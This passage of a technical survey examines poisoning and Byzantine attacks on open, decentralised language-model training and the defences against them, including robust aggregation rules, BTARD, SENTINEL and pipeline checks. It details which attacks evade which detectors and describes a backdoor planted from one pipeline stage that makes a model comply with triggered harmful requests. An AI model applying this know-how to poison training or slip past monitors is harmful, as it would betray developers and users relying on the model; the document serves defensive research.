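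Their finding that simple bounds on updates help still holds. A bound prevents one enormous update from ruining the model, and that protection matters more in a run with a few powerful workers than in training a phone keyboard. It is less certain how well a bound protects the model when 5% of workers are hostile. At 1%, norm bounding made poisoning nearly harmless in most of their tests. At 10%, in the CIFAR10 tests of Mozaffari and colleagues, the model under norm bounding never got above 52.5% accuracy with fake workers or 41.7% with hijacked ones. Shejwalkar and colleagues' unattacked model reached 86.6% in a similar set-up. For backdoors, *RoFL* (2021) found that attacks became more effective as the attacker controlled more workers per round, even with a bound.

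### Admission rules and what a head count misses

An open run cannot rely on a large population to dilute attackers, so the hostile share depends largely on its rules for admitting workers. With a whitelist, the estimate depends on how many approved parties might cheat or be hacked, rather than on how many identities an attacker can create. Suppose each of 20 approved workers has a 1% chance of being hostile at some point, independently of the others. The chance of two or more hostile workers is then only 1.7%, but the chance of at least one is 18%, which is too high to ignore, so it would be reasonable to plan for one.

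The weak part of that estimate is the assumption that workers turn hostile independently. Several workers may belong to one organisation, rent from one cloud provider or run the same vulnerable program, so a single break-in could compromise all of them. The coordinator should count the parties that control workers and look for these shared dependencies. A contract makes deliberate cheating less likely, as Shejwalkar and colleagues argued for banks and hospitals. But approval alone does not put volunteers under contract or secure their machines.

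Without a whitelist, the number of identities says little about the number of people behind them. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018) identified the underlying problem: if every worker has equal influence, enough fake identities can overpower any number of honest workers. With h honest workers and a hostile identities, the hostile share is

a/(h + a)

If there are 19 honest workers, one hostile identity makes up 5% of the total, seven make up 27% and 19 make up half. If identities are free, an attacker can add as many as it needs to reach the share it wants.

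In April 2024 about 1.8 million fake graphics processors tried to connect to io.net, a computing network that pays people for the use of their hardware, according to its chief executive in The Block's *Solana-based DePIN io.net CEO claims network was attacked in detailed postmortem*. Protos' *Solana project CEO says 'sybil attackers' gamed metric hoping for airdrop* describes people faking hardware to qualify for an expected handout of the project's crypto tokens, so the motive was money rather than sabotage. A training run therefore cannot treat a worker's own report of its hardware as evidence that the hardware exists.

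*Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (2021), which deals with runs that anyone may join midway, measures the attacker's share by computing power instead. It treats an attacker with a fraction δ of the total computing power as controlling δn of n identical computers, and requires δ to be below one half. An attacker then gains nothing by registering one machine under a hundred identities, provided the coordinator can verify that each identity has done its own share of the work.

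If the coordinator can enforce a large hardware requirement, an attacker must pay for that hardware for each identity. Covenant-72B required eight B200 processors per worker. If the 19 honest workers in the imagined run each had eight, an attacker would need 56 processors to reach 27% of the run and 152 to reach half. But the requirement also keeps out honest people with smaller machines, so a single hostile worker would make up 5% of the run. *Agora* (2026) describes the opposite choice, a permissionless run in which 330 machines, mostly with consumer graphics processors, contributed over 40 days. If 330 honest machines of equal power were online at once, one hostile machine would make up 0.3% of the run, and an attacker would need 18 to pass 5%. Those 18 could still be cheaper than one worker with eight B200s, so using many small machines limits the influence of one careless or faulty participant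 more than that of an attacker who can pay for several machines.

Attackers can also rent hardware, and they need it only for the rounds they attack. Wen and colleagues inserted a backdoor during the first 500 rounds, and it still worked after 1,500 more rounds without the attacker. An estimate for a permissionless run should use the largest share of workers that someone could afford to control for a short time, because an average over the whole run would hide a brief takeover.

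## Limiting what one update can do to the average

If one worker in 20 may be hostile, the coordinator needs a way of combining updates that keeps that worker from steering the model. A plain average offers no protection. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that a single worker who knows the other updates can make the average equal anything it likes. To produce the result U in the run of 20, it sends

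20U − (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ₁₉)

Fixed weights do not help, because the attacker can adjust for them in the same way. Robust aggregation therefore needs something other than a weighted average.

### The main rules

Suppose five honest workers send updates of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 for one weight, and a hostile worker sends −20. The mean of the honest updates is 1.0, but the mean of all six is −2.5, which moves the weight the wrong way.

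Norm clipping is another name for norm bounding. With τ as the length limit, the coordinator averages the updates after this change:

Δᵢ ← Δᵢ × min(1, τ/‖Δᵢ‖)

Here ‖Δᵢ‖ is the length of the whole update, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared entries. With τ = 1, the −20 becomes −1, the 1.1 becomes 1.0, and the average is 0.65. If b of the n workers are hostile, together they can contribute at most bτ/n to the average, so the harm they can do grows in proportion to their number. Gauntlet, a scoring system for open training runs, rescales updates for a similar reason.

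The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each weight separately, or the average of the two middle values if the number of workers is even. In the example it gives 1.0. Trimmed mean computes

(x₍ₘ₊₁₎ + … + x₍ₙ₋ₘ₎)/(n − 2m)

from the sorted values. With m = 1 it drops −20 and 1.1 and returns 0.975.

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, compares whole updates. It scores each update by summing its squared distances to the n − f − 2 updates nearest to it, where f is the number of hostile workers it must tolerate. It then uses the update with the lowest score and discards the rest. In the example, with f = 1, an update of 1.0 scores 0.01 and the hostile one scores about 1,319. Krum counts only near neighbours because two hostile workers could cooperate to defeat a score that covered all distances. One would send an enormous update to drag the centre of the group away, and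 the other would send an update at that centre and be selected.

Krum needs n to exceed 2f + 2, so it can tolerate eight hostile workers among 20. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) adapts it to tolerate any minority of hostile workers. MultiKrum, a common variant, averages several low-scoring updates. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues gave the first proof of its robustness in *Byzantine Machine Learning* (2026).

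CenteredClip comes from Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*. Instead of clipping each update, it clips the update's difference from a guess v, which is usually the previous round's result:

v ← v + (1/n) × Σ (Δᵢ − v) × min(1, τ/‖Δᵢ − v‖)

If the guess v starts at 0.9 and τ is 0.2, one pass gives 0.95, and repeated passes settle at 0.96. Norm clipping is the special case with one pass and a starting guess of zero.

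| Rule | Result in the example | Coordinator's work | Hostile share for which a guarantee exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | −2.5 | Grows with n | None |
| Norm clipping, τ = 1 | 0.65 | Grows with n | No fixed limit, but harm grows with the share |
| Coordinate-wise median | 1.0 | Grows with n | Under one half |
| Trimmed mean, m = 1 | 0.975 | Slightly more, for sorting | Under one half, if m is at least the number of hostile workers |
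| Krum, f = 1 | 1.0 | Grows with n² | Just under one half |
| CenteredClip, τ = 0.2 | 0.96 | Grows with n, for each pass | 10% in the original proof |

A guarantee only limits the error, and the limits differ widely between rules. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2026) compares them by a coefficient ν. The squared distance between a rule's result and the honest mean is at most ν times the honest updates' average squared distance from that mean. For one hostile worker in 20, the paper's formulas give a ν of 0.12 for a close relative of CenteredClip, 0.44 for trimmed mean, 4.5 for the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates) and 8 for Krum. No rule can guarantee less than 0.056 in this case. Krum does badly partly because it keeps only one update out of 20, along with all of that update's noise.

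Some rules misestimate the average even when every worker is honest. Karimireddy and colleagues give the example of a skewed distribution with a mean of 1.5 and a median of 1.26, where a median-based rule misses the mean however many workers there are. They advise caution with medians and Krum in language tasks, where a few examples tend to produce very large gradients.

### Small deviations that add up

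Every rule in the table except the plain mean deals tolerably with −20. A better attacker sends something plausible. In the attack from *A Little Is Enough* (2019), the hostile workers estimate the mean μ and standard deviation s of the honest values for each weight, and all send

μ − zs

where z is small enough to keep the value within the honest range. Suppose the honest updates are −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3, with a mean of 1, and the hostile worker sends −1. The plain mean falls to 0.67, the median and the trimmed mean (m = 1) fall to 0.5, and Krum returns 0. The robust rules do worse than the average here because they discard or ignore the honest 3 at the other end. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* notes the same pattern: this attack does more damage to medians and clipping than to an undefended mean.

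The attack gains strength over many rounds because honest noise points in a new direction each time and mostly cancels, while the hostile shift keeps its direction. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that a rule which uses only the current round's updates cannot remove the resulting error, however long training continues. Their theorem requires about 23 hostile workers for a run of 128 rounds, so it does not strictly apply to a run of 20, but the mechanism behind it does not depend on that number.

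Their remedy is worker momentum. Each worker sends a running average of its gradients,

mᵢ ← βmᵢ + (1 − β)gᵢ

and the coordinator applies a robust rule to these averages. With β = 0.9, the average covers about ten gradients, which reduces the variance of the honest noise at least tenfold but leaves a constant hostile shift as it was. A shift of one standard deviation, unremarkable in a single round, becomes a shift of more than three. In tests on small photographs with 25 workers, of whom five or eleven were hostile, momentum generally improved every rule, and CenteredClip did best in nearly all cases.

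Momentum helps only if the coordinator can tell which updates came from the same worker. If the set of hostile workers changes every round, the error returns for every algorithm, so Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering participants in advance. A permissionless run has this problem whenever a banned worker can return under a new name with no history.

### When honest workers have different data

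Attacks that use small deviations work because honest updates also differ from one another, and they vary more when workers have different data. Momentum does not remove the variation caused by data, because a worker with unusual data produces unusual gradients in every round.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, designed an attack that exploits such differences. In the mimic attack, all the hostile workers copy one honest worker. Their updates are genuine, so there is nothing false to detect, but the copied worker's data counts several times over. The defence they propose, bucketing, sorts the updates into random groups of s, averages each group and applies a robust rule to the group averages. They tested both on handwritten digits with 25 workers, five of them hostile, and groups of two:

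| Rule | Accuracy with IID data | Accuracy with non-IID data | Non-IID data with bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 93.2% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 90.4% | 37.3% | 53.2% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 90.8% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Geometric median | 92.9% | 78.9% | 91.2% |
| CenteredClip | 93.2% | 91.5% | 92.6% |

Bucketing reduces the variance between honest inputs by a factor of s, but one hostile update contaminates its whole group. In the run of 20, pairing the updates turns one hostile input in 20 into one in ten. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) points out that an unlucky random grouping may not reduce the differences at all, which the attacker can exploit in that round. The paper's alternative, nearest-neighbour mixing, replaces each update with an average of the updates closest to it. In the paper's tests, this method estimated the honest mean more accurately than bucketing.

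No rule removes the problem completely. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, no algorithm can avoid an error proportional to (b/n) × ζ², the part of Allouah and colleagues' bound that comes from differences in data. Differences in data also reduce the number of hostile workers that any algorithm can tolerate. Gaucher and colleagues state the limit as

f/n ≤ 1/(2 + B²)

where B measures how far honest gradients differ from one another relative to the size of their mean. With B = 0 the limit is one half, and with B² = 8 it is 10%.

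Models large enough to fit every worker's data perfectly are an exception, because the honest gradients all shrink to zero and a persistent attacker stands out. Assuming a perfect fit is reasonable for many image classifiers but not for pretraining, where no model predicts every next word of the text. Giving workers similar data is the more practical solution.

### Clipping combined with spot checks

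Robust aggregation limits the damage per round but leaves the attacker in the run. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*, by Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues, combines CenteredClip with random checks that lead to bans. Its protocol, BTARD (Byzantine-Tolerant All-Reduce), was designed for volunteers training on public data, with no trusted coordinator. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Every worker computes a gradient on a batch that a public random seed determines. It cuts the gradient into n parts and broadcasts a hash of each, a short fingerprint that commits it to those values.
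2. Worker j collects the jth part from everyone, combines the parts with CenteredClip, broadcasts a hash of the result and returns the result to the others.
3. The workers jointly generate a random number that none of them can predict or control. They use it to test whether each result really came from CenteredClip. The clipped differences from a correct result add up to zero, so each worker multiplies its own difference by a random direction and broadcasts the single number that comes out. These numbers must also add up to zero.
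4. The same random number selects some workers as validators and assigns each a target. The validator recomputes the target's gradient from the public seed, instead of computing a gradient of its own for the next step.
5. If a validator reports a mismatch, everyone recomputes the disputed gradient. The protocol bans the target if the accusation was right and the accuser if it was wrong.

A worker may also remove any other worker by giving up its own place. This deals with offences that are hard to prove, such as refusing to send data. Each use removes at least one hostile worker and at most one honest one, so a hostile minority cannot gain from it. The data each worker sends and receives grows with d + n², where d is the number of weights and n is the number of workers. For a large model, the n² term is negligible.

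A newcomer's gradients do not count until validators have approved T of them. If one machine does half the required work for each of two identities, each identity passes all T checks with probability (1/2)ᵀ. With T = 10, the attacker can expect about 0.002 trusted identities, compared with one if it had done all the work for a single identity.

The first experiments trained ResNet-18, an image classifier, on CIFAR10 with 16 workers, seven of them hostile. The hostile workers behaved honestly for 1,000 steps and then attacked at every step until BTARD banned them, which usually took fewer than 150 steps. With strong clipping and one validator per step, the model recovered from every attack except the one from *A Little Is Enough*. Recovering from that attack required two validators, or an eighth of the computing power. Robust rules without checks failed against most of the attacks, even with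 a trusted server, and the coordinate-wise median failed to train the model even when nobody attacked. With no attackers, strong clipping reduced final accuracy by 0.6%.

The team then pretrained ALBERT-large, again with seven hostile workers among 16. This language model reuses the same weights in all its layers to keep its gradients small. Clipping alone raised the loss by at most 1.3%. Attacks sometimes raised the loss sharply, but the model recovered in much less time than retraining would have taken. The defence also worked in a larger test with 31 hostile workers among 64, which was run once for each of two attacks. The extra computation took less than 4% of the time for each step.

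These are strong results for a nearly even split between honest and hostile workers, but the ALBERT tests omitted the most subtle attacks. These were *A Little Is Enough* and a similar attack in which hostile workers send a small negative multiple of the honest average. Both need an extra exchange of data at every step, which the team found too hard to run efficiently across real machines. The evidence that BTARD withstands small, consistent deviations therefore comes from the image classifier.

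### Muon and more realistic assumptions

Two papers from 2026 bring the theory closer to how people train language models. The first, *Byzantine-Robust Muon* by Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik (2026), uses Muon, a recent optimizer that treats a layer's weights as a matrix and adjusts the momentum so that the step is equally strong in every direction the matrix can act on. Their method uses a robust rule to combine the momentum that workers send, then applies the Muon adjustment to the result, so the size of the shared step doesn't depend on the size of the incoming updates. They prove that training approaches a point where the gradient is small, up to an error that depends on the share of hostile workers and how much the workers' data differ.

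With five hostile workers among 25, their method trained an 11-million-parameter ResNet-18 to 74.0% accuracy under an adaptive attack, compared with 41.3% for the next best method. Much of that gap exists because Muon is a better optimizer in this setting. Without an attack, the two methods reached 88.0% and 54.3%, so the attack lowered their accuracy by 14 and 13 points. When Malinovsky and colleagues started two methods from the same trained model, Muon's advantage in resisting attacks shrank to one or two points.

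The largest test used a language model with 38 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories by seven honest workers and two hostile ones. Under the strongest attack, perplexity per byte rose from 1.875 to 1.938 with Muon and from 2.268 to 2.358 with AdamW. Neither model collapsed, and the difference in damage between them was too small to be sure it was real.

The paper also shows how much the apparent value of a defence depends on the attack. Under the milder attacks, a plain mean matched or beat the geometric median in all 12 comparisons. In an adaptive attack, the attacker tried four candidate updates against the geometric median each round and sent the most harmful. Accuracy under the plain mean fell from 88.7% to 10.0%, which is random guessing, while accuracy under the geometric median was 36.5%. A moderate amount of momentum, which averages gradients over time, worked best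 against the adaptive attack. Accuracy was 82.7% when each new gradient made up 30% of the average, compared with 73.4% with no averaging and 51.0% when each new gradient made up 3%.

Bolatov, Horváth and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L₀, L₁)-Smoothness*, address a different gap. Most proofs assume that the gradient changes at a limited rate as the weights move, with the same limit everywhere. In deep networks the rate tends to increase with the size of the gradient, so a step that is safe in one place may be far too long in another. Their method divides the combined momentum v by its own length,

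w ← w − γv/‖v‖

so every step has length γ. After K steps, the remaining gradient is at most proportional to 1/K^(1/4), plus a term proportional to ζ. The first part falls slowly, since halving it takes 16 times as many steps, but the second disappears if all workers draw on the same data. They tested the method on a language model with 0.4 million parameters, trained on Shakespeare by 20 workers, three of them hostile. When the hostile workers reversed their gradients and the coordinator used Krum, perplexity was 10.3, compared with 11.7 for ordinary momentum.

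### Choosing a rule for an open run

If an open run distributes its text at random, ζ is close to zero, which removes the permanent error in these proofs and leaves the mimic attack little to exploit. The first column of the digits table is therefore a better guide to such a run than the second.

Honest updates may be almost at right angles to one another, as they were in Decoupled DiLoCo, and this is a serious problem for Krum. The proof by Blanchard and colleagues requires the true gradient to be longer than some multiple of the typical error in an honest update. With one hostile worker in 20, that multiple is 6.5, so the average cosine similarity between honest updates must exceed 0.97, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

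Krum can also fail without a sophisticated attack. If all honest updates have length L and are at right angles to each other, any two of them are 1.41L apart, but an update of all zeros is only L from each. Krum would choose the zeros, and the model would stop learning. A free-rider who submits zeros to avoid doing the work could cause this by accident.

Norm clipping works better, but its protection also depends on how similar the honest workers' updates are. Suppose one of 20 workers is hostile, all updates have the same length, and the hostile update points directly against the sum of the others. It cancels 1/19, or about 5%, of the honest workers' progress if their updates are identical, and 1/√19, or about 23%, if their updates are at right angles to each other. In the right-angle case, four hostile workers could cancel all the progress of the other 16.

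Worker momentum would help to expose such an attacker, but standard DiLoCo applies its outer momentum after averaging, when the workers' updates can no longer be told apart. Sarfi and colleagues tested a version of DiLoCo with a separate outer momentum for each worker, though for compression rather than security. If the coordinator had room for 20 more copies of the model, it could calculate these momenta itself from the updates it receives, so that workers could not falsify them. The drawback is delay, since an average over ten rounds covers 8% of a 128-round run.

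Compression rules out some defences. With SparseLoCo, each worker sends about 3% of the entries, so on average fewer than one worker in a run of 20 sends a value for any given weight. The coordinate-wise median is then zero almost everywhere. Trimmed mean with m = 1 discards every value that only one worker sent, and the loss is permanent because the worker has already subtracted that value from its error buffer. Norm clipping and CenteredClip still work because they use only the length of a whole update, or of its difference from a guess at the average, but they do not protect the weights for which no honest worker sends a value.

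With so few workers, the amount of computation is not a concern, since Krum needs only 190 distances for 20 workers. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) shows that the error an attacker can cause under a median or trimmed mean falls with the square root of the number of examples behind each honest gradient, which favours a few powerful workers. But each discarded update is a larger loss when there are few workers, and a trimmed mean with m = 4 discards 40% of the values in a run of 20.

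When there are few rounds, spot checks also leave a hostile worker unchecked for a larger share of training. If the coordinator checked one randomly chosen worker per round, the hostile worker would take part in 20 rounds on average before its first check. That is 0.08% of the 25,000 steps in the ResNet-18 experiment, but 16% of a 128-round DiLoCo run.

Guarantees for weight-by-weight rules weaken as models grow. An attacker can shift each of a model's d weights by a small, plausible amount, and the total length of the shift grows with √d. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) points out that the best possible rules can avoid this growth in the worst case, but medians and trimmed means cannot. Their bound is about 80 times looser for a model with 72 billion parameters than for ResNet-18, which has 11 million. Karimireddy and colleagues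 note that many of the better rules need computation that grows with d², which would be about 5 × 10²¹ operations per round for the 72-billion-parameter model.

For a run like the imagined one, clipping whole updates is the most practical of these rules. The coordinator can set τ to the median length of the round's updates, which one hostile worker in 20 can hardly change. Clipping works whether or not the updates are compressed. It does not stop a patient attacker who stays within the limit, and it offers little protection against backdoors, which may need only small changes. The coordinator has to defend against backdoors by examining what an update does to the model, or whether the worker did its assigned training.

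## Protecting runs that split the model into stages

Clipping whole updates requires every worker to train a copy of the whole model. For a large model, that requirement excludes most volunteers. At four bytes per number, a 72-billion-parameter model needs 1.15 terabytes for its weights, their gradient and AdamW's two running averages, while a good consumer graphics card has 24 gigabytes of memory. Pipeline parallelism lets volunteers with such cards take part by giving each worker only a few layers. It also changes what a hostile worker can do and what its neighbours can check.

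### How a pipeline trains a model

A network computes its output layer by layer, so a coordinator can divide it into consecutive groups of layers, or stages. Stage s, with weights θₛ, computes

hₛ = fₛ(hₛ₋₁; θₛ)

where h₀ is the input text and the later values of h are lists of numbers called activations. A training step has a forward and a backward pass:

1. The first worker runs its layers on a few passages of text and sends the activations to the second.
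2. Each later worker runs its own layers on what it receives and passes the result on. The last worker computes the loss.
3. The last worker sends back the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations it received.
4. Each worker uses the gradient that reaches it to compute the gradient for its own weights, which it keeps, and the gradient for its own input, which it sends to the stage before.

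To keep all the stages busy, the run splits each batch into microbatches and sends them through one after another. *Systems for Parallel and Distributed Large-Model Deep Learning Training* (2023) describes how each stage adds up the gradients from its microbatches before it changes any weights.

Open runs usually give each stage to several workers. *SWARM Parallelism* (2023) introduced a design in which each microbatch can go to any worker in the next stage. Faster workers receive more microbatches, and workers in the same stage average their gradients. If the imagined run of 20 had five stages with four workers each, no worker would compute a full update, and the hostile worker would make up 25% of its stage but only 5% of the run.

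### How an error spreads

Suppose three stages each multiply their input by a single weight, currently 1. The input is 1, the right output is 2, and the loss is half the squared error. Without an attack, the output is 1 and the gradient for every weight is −1, so each worker raises its weight. If the middle worker sends −1 instead of 1 but handles the backward pass honestly, the output becomes −1, the error goes from −1 to −3, and the gradient for the last weight becomes (−3) × (−1) = 3. The first and last workers follow the procedure exactly, but the last worker lowers its weight when it should raise it, and the first worker receives a gradient three times too large.

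False activations harm every stage, because later workers get wrong inputs and earlier ones get gradients computed from a wrong loss. False gradients harm only the earlier stages. Later layers can also magnify an error. If each stage magnifies it by 20%, it grows about sixfold over ten stages, and a detector may first flag it at an honest worker far from the source.

Lu, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, were early to describe this threat and explained why defences from federated learning do not fit. Robust aggregation compares values that should be similar. In a single pipeline, only one worker computes each stage, so there is nothing to compare its output with. When a stage has several workers, they process different text, and activations vary more with the text than gradients do. The next stage also cannot use an average of these activations, because it needs the activations for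 a particular passage. Robust aggregation can still combine the weight gradients within a stage, but an honest worker that received bad input may produce wrong gradients.

### Repeating the previous stage's work

Lu and colleagues tested two simple attacks on language models that they were fine-tuning (training further on a specific body of text) across six machines. One hostile stage either reversed the sign of its activations or replaced its gradients with random noise. At an attack rate of 0.7, final perplexity was between 1.8 and 87 times that of the unattacked model. At a rate of 0.3, the attacked model did better than the unattacked one in seven of 12 comparisons. The team suspected that the unattacked models had overfitted (learned their training text too closely), so they are a poor baseline.

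The proposed defence gives each worker a copy of the previous stage's layers. Before worker i runs its own layers, it

1. receives the input that worker i−1 claims to have used, along with that worker's output;
2. checks the claimed input against what worker i−2 sent, which it receives directly;
3. runs the copied layers on that input and compares the result with the claimed output.

Without the second check, a hostile worker could invent an input and process it correctly.

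A mismatch does not identify the culprit, because the worker that reports it may be lying. If a trusted server relays all the traffic, the culprit must be either that worker or the one before it, so the server skips both stages for that step. In all eight comparisons, models trained under attack with this defence had lower perplexity than models trained without an attack. For a 7-billion-parameter model on scientific abstracts, perplexity was 59 without an attack, 818 with one, and 28 with the attack and the defence. Lu and colleagues think that skipping layers reduced overfitting. The defence clearly prevented collapse, but the baseline was so weak that the results don't show how much skipping layers would harm a well-tuned run.

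The team's claim of 100% detection rests on logic rather than measurement, and assumes a single hostile stage. If two neighbouring workers are hostile, the second can simply accept the first one's false output. The defence also requires each worker to hold about twice as many layers, which undermines the reason for splitting the model. *SENTINEL* puts the cost of duplicating all the work at half the run's speed, or 6,483 tokens per second instead of 12,966. (The general problem of checking work by recomputing it comes up again with proof-of-learning.)

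### SENTINEL: comparing traffic with a running average

Pluralis Research, the company that runs Agora, developed SENTINEL to avoid this duplication. Trusted machines called verifiers sit between the stages and relay all activations and gradients. For each stage, a verifier keeps a running average of the activations from its d workers:

mₜ = βmₜ₋₁ + (1 − β) × (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_d)/d

The main tests used β = 0.9. A second average, with β = 0.8, covers the gradients that workers send back. The verifier needs no graphics card because it never repeats a worker's calculation. Pluralis priced a verifier at about $0.15 an hour on Amazon's cloud, compared with $1.21 for a worker.

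The verifier measures how far each new message is from the running average in four ways: the mean absolute difference, the squared difference after rescaling both to the same spread, the share of entries with opposite signs, and the sliced Wasserstein distance, which compares the overall distribution of values. It raises an alarm if any of these distances is unusual for that stage. With q₁, q₂ and q₃ for the lower quartile, median and upper quartile of recent honest distances, the test for a distance D is

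|D − q₂| ≥ k(q₃ − q₁)

If the quartiles are 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 and k is 1.5, the verifier accepts distances between 0.7 and 1.3. It adjusts k during training to keep false alarms rare, typically below 1%.

Bad activations from stage 3 can make honest workers in stages 4 and 5 look abnormal too. When a verifier flags a worker, it therefore notifies the later verifiers that the microbatch is tainted, so that they don't flag their own workers for it or add it to their averages. During the backward pass, the affected workers receive the stored average gradient instead of the real one. A worker is removed after five violations, or after one that exceeds the threshold a hundredfold, and 100 clean steps in a row erase one violation from its record. If more than half of a stage's workers look abnormal at once, the verifier treats this as a shift in training itself and takes no action.

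The main experiment trained a 0.6-billion-parameter language model for 5,000 steps, with 16 stages of eight workers each. Two workers in each stage were hostile, and a quarter of the hostile workers attacked at a time. Without an attack, the loss was 3.82.

| What hostile workers sent | Loss without SENTINEL | Loss with SENTINEL | Hostile workers caught | Average steps before a ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
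| Activations of zero | 11.76 | 3.81 | 100% | 6.5 |
| Activations with all signs reversed | 4.11 | 3.82 | 100% | 6.4 |
| Activations from 100 steps earlier | 7.68 | 3.84 | 100% | 13 |
| Gradients from 100 steps earlier | 10.16 | 3.83 | 100% | 7 |
| Gradients replaced by noise of plausible size | 4.18 | 3.94 | 79% | 211 |
| Gradients with all signs reversed | 3.89 | 3.89 | 0% | Never banned |
| Gradients with 1% of signs reversed | 3.98 | 3.99 | 0% | Never banned |

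SENTINEL also worked in larger and longer runs, though less accurately. With 176 workers training a 4-billion-parameter model under mixed activation attacks, it caught 69% of the hostile workers, and the loss was 3.71, compared with 3.67 for an unattacked run. In runs of 30,000 steps, half the workers in each attacked stage were hostile, but only one attacked at a time. SENTINEL caught 86% to 92% of them. It did worst with a 1.2-billion-parameter model. It missed every worker that added random noise to that model's training, and when workers sent old activations, nearly two-thirds of those it banned were honest.

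### What SENTINEL misses

The Pluralis team argues that attacks which escape detection do little harm, but the last two rows of the table are hard to reconcile with this. A loss of 3.99 instead of 3.82 means a perplexity about 19% higher, a large increase for a model that took thousands of steps to train.

Reversed gradients probably go undetected because gradients average out close to zero. If honest entries are 0.3 and −0.3 and the running average is 0, reversing the signs leaves each entry's distance from that average unchanged. Activations have a more stable average, so reversed activations stand out. This does not explain why reversing 1% of the signs did more harm than reversing them all.

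The same example reveals a gap in the paper's proof that undetected workers can do only limited damage. The proof shows that small enough changes go undetected. To support the claim, it would have to prove that all undetected changes are small, but a reversed gradient is a large change that goes undetected.

The team also tested attackers who knew the method and kept their own running average to imitate the verifier's. SENTINEL caught all of them. But without a defense these attacks raised the loss to about 7.8, so they did not test SENTINEL against the slow, slight deviations that defeat robust aggregation.

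SENTINEL requires the verifiers to be honest, along with the workers that hold the first layer and the last two. In the main tests, only honest workers took part in the first 1,000 steps, so that hostile workers could not distort the initial averages. Every stage also needs an honest majority, which random assignment does not ensure. The main experiment placed exactly two hostile workers in each group of eight. If each worker were instead independently hostile with a probability of 25%, there would be an 86% chance that at least one of the 16 stages had four or more hostile workers out of eight. At 10% the chance would be about 8%, and at 5% about 0.6%.

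Flexible routing adds another risk. In SWARM, machines called trainers send microbatches through the stages, and Pluralis made them the verifiers. A hostile worker that one trainer misses will eventually handle every trainer's microbatches. It can then distort all their averages until honest workers in its stage look abnormal. In a test with 128 workers on separate cloud machines, SENTINEL caught two-thirds of the hostile workers that used mixed attacks and banned no honest workers. Three-eighths of the workers in the attacked stages were hostile.

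Newer systems may have nowhere to run the verifiers. Pluralis Research's *What is Agora?* says its September 2026 run replaced centralised trainers with direct routing between workers, so no trusted machine relays the traffic that SENTINEL needs to inspect.

### A backdoor planted from one stage

SENTINEL was designed to stop attacks that disrupt training and does not cover backdoors. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) showed that a worker can plant a backdoor without seeing the model's input or output text. The team, led from the decentralised training company Gensyn, fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on conversations about finance. They split the model into four stages of four layers each, and the attacker held the second stage.

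When a harmful request contained the trigger word, the finished model complied 94% of the time, whereas a model fine-tuned without the attack complied with 20% of harmful requests. The attack hardly affected the loss on the finance task, so an operator monitoring that loss would have seen nothing wrong. Further safety training did not remove the backdoor, which still worked for more than 60% of harmful requests. Gensyn's *Backdoor in the Middle* concludes that checks based on how well the model is learning may provide no security against such an attack.

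The result covers one small model and a short fine-tuning run of 750 steps. The attacker also needed the original model and had to know which layers it would hold, but both conditions are easy to meet when people fine-tune a public model. Pretraining starts from random weights that change greatly, so an attacker would have less to prepare from, and the experiment does not show whether the backdoor would survive there. In the experiment, the attacker held the only copy of its stage, so its weights went directly into the finished model.

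### Comparing workers that hold the same layers

When several workers run the same stage, their weight gradients are comparable, so the coordinator can combine them with a robust rule. This restores some of the protection available in federated learning. Pluralis added Krum to SENTINEL in a run where three of the eight workers in each stage were hostile. Training reached a loss of 3.87, so the two defences can work together, though the attackers tampered with the traffic between stages and not with the averaging.

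The number of peers is the main constraint. The run of 20 could use any of these layouts:

| Stages | Workers per stage | One hostile worker's share of its stage | Hostile workers per stage that Krum tolerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 100% | 0 |
| 10 | 2 | 50% | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 25% | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 20% | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 10% | 3 |
| 1 (no split) | 20 | 5% | 8 |

With two workers per stage, a coordinator can tell from a disagreement that something is wrong, but not which worker caused it. With four, a coordinate-wise median can withstand one hostile worker but not two, and a second hostile worker placed at random has a 3/19 (16%) chance of landing in the same stage as the first. A coordinator should therefore use as few stages as the workers' memory allows, and assign workers to them at random so that attackers cannot choose to share a stage.

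Karimireddy and colleagues found that keeping a history, through worker momentum, improves robust aggregation. A history also helps when the model is split into stages. Pluralis tested SENTINEL against old-activation attacks without its running average, using only the current average of the stage for comparison. Of the workers SENTINEL banned, 77% were honest, and the loss rose to 6.25. With the running average, it banned only hostile workers and the loss was 3.83. A shared history works here because the workers' data is IID, which it would not be on phones.

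Comparing workers within a stage has the same weakness as robust aggregation, because a hostile worker can stay within the range of honest variation. Some pipeline designs save communication in ways that widen that range. According to Pluralis Research's *Training Architecture*, Agora's workers train independently for five steps at a time, then average only 5% of their weights. Each weight is therefore averaged only once every 20 rounds, and copies of the same stage drift apart. If an attacker planted a backdoor like the one Ersoy and colleagues planted, honest copies would dilute the attacker's changes and give the coordinator something to compare them with. But the coordinator would have to distinguish a small, deliberate change in the weights from ordinary drift, and the loss and the traffic between stages might not reveal the difference.

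## Judging whether small-model poisoning results hold for language models

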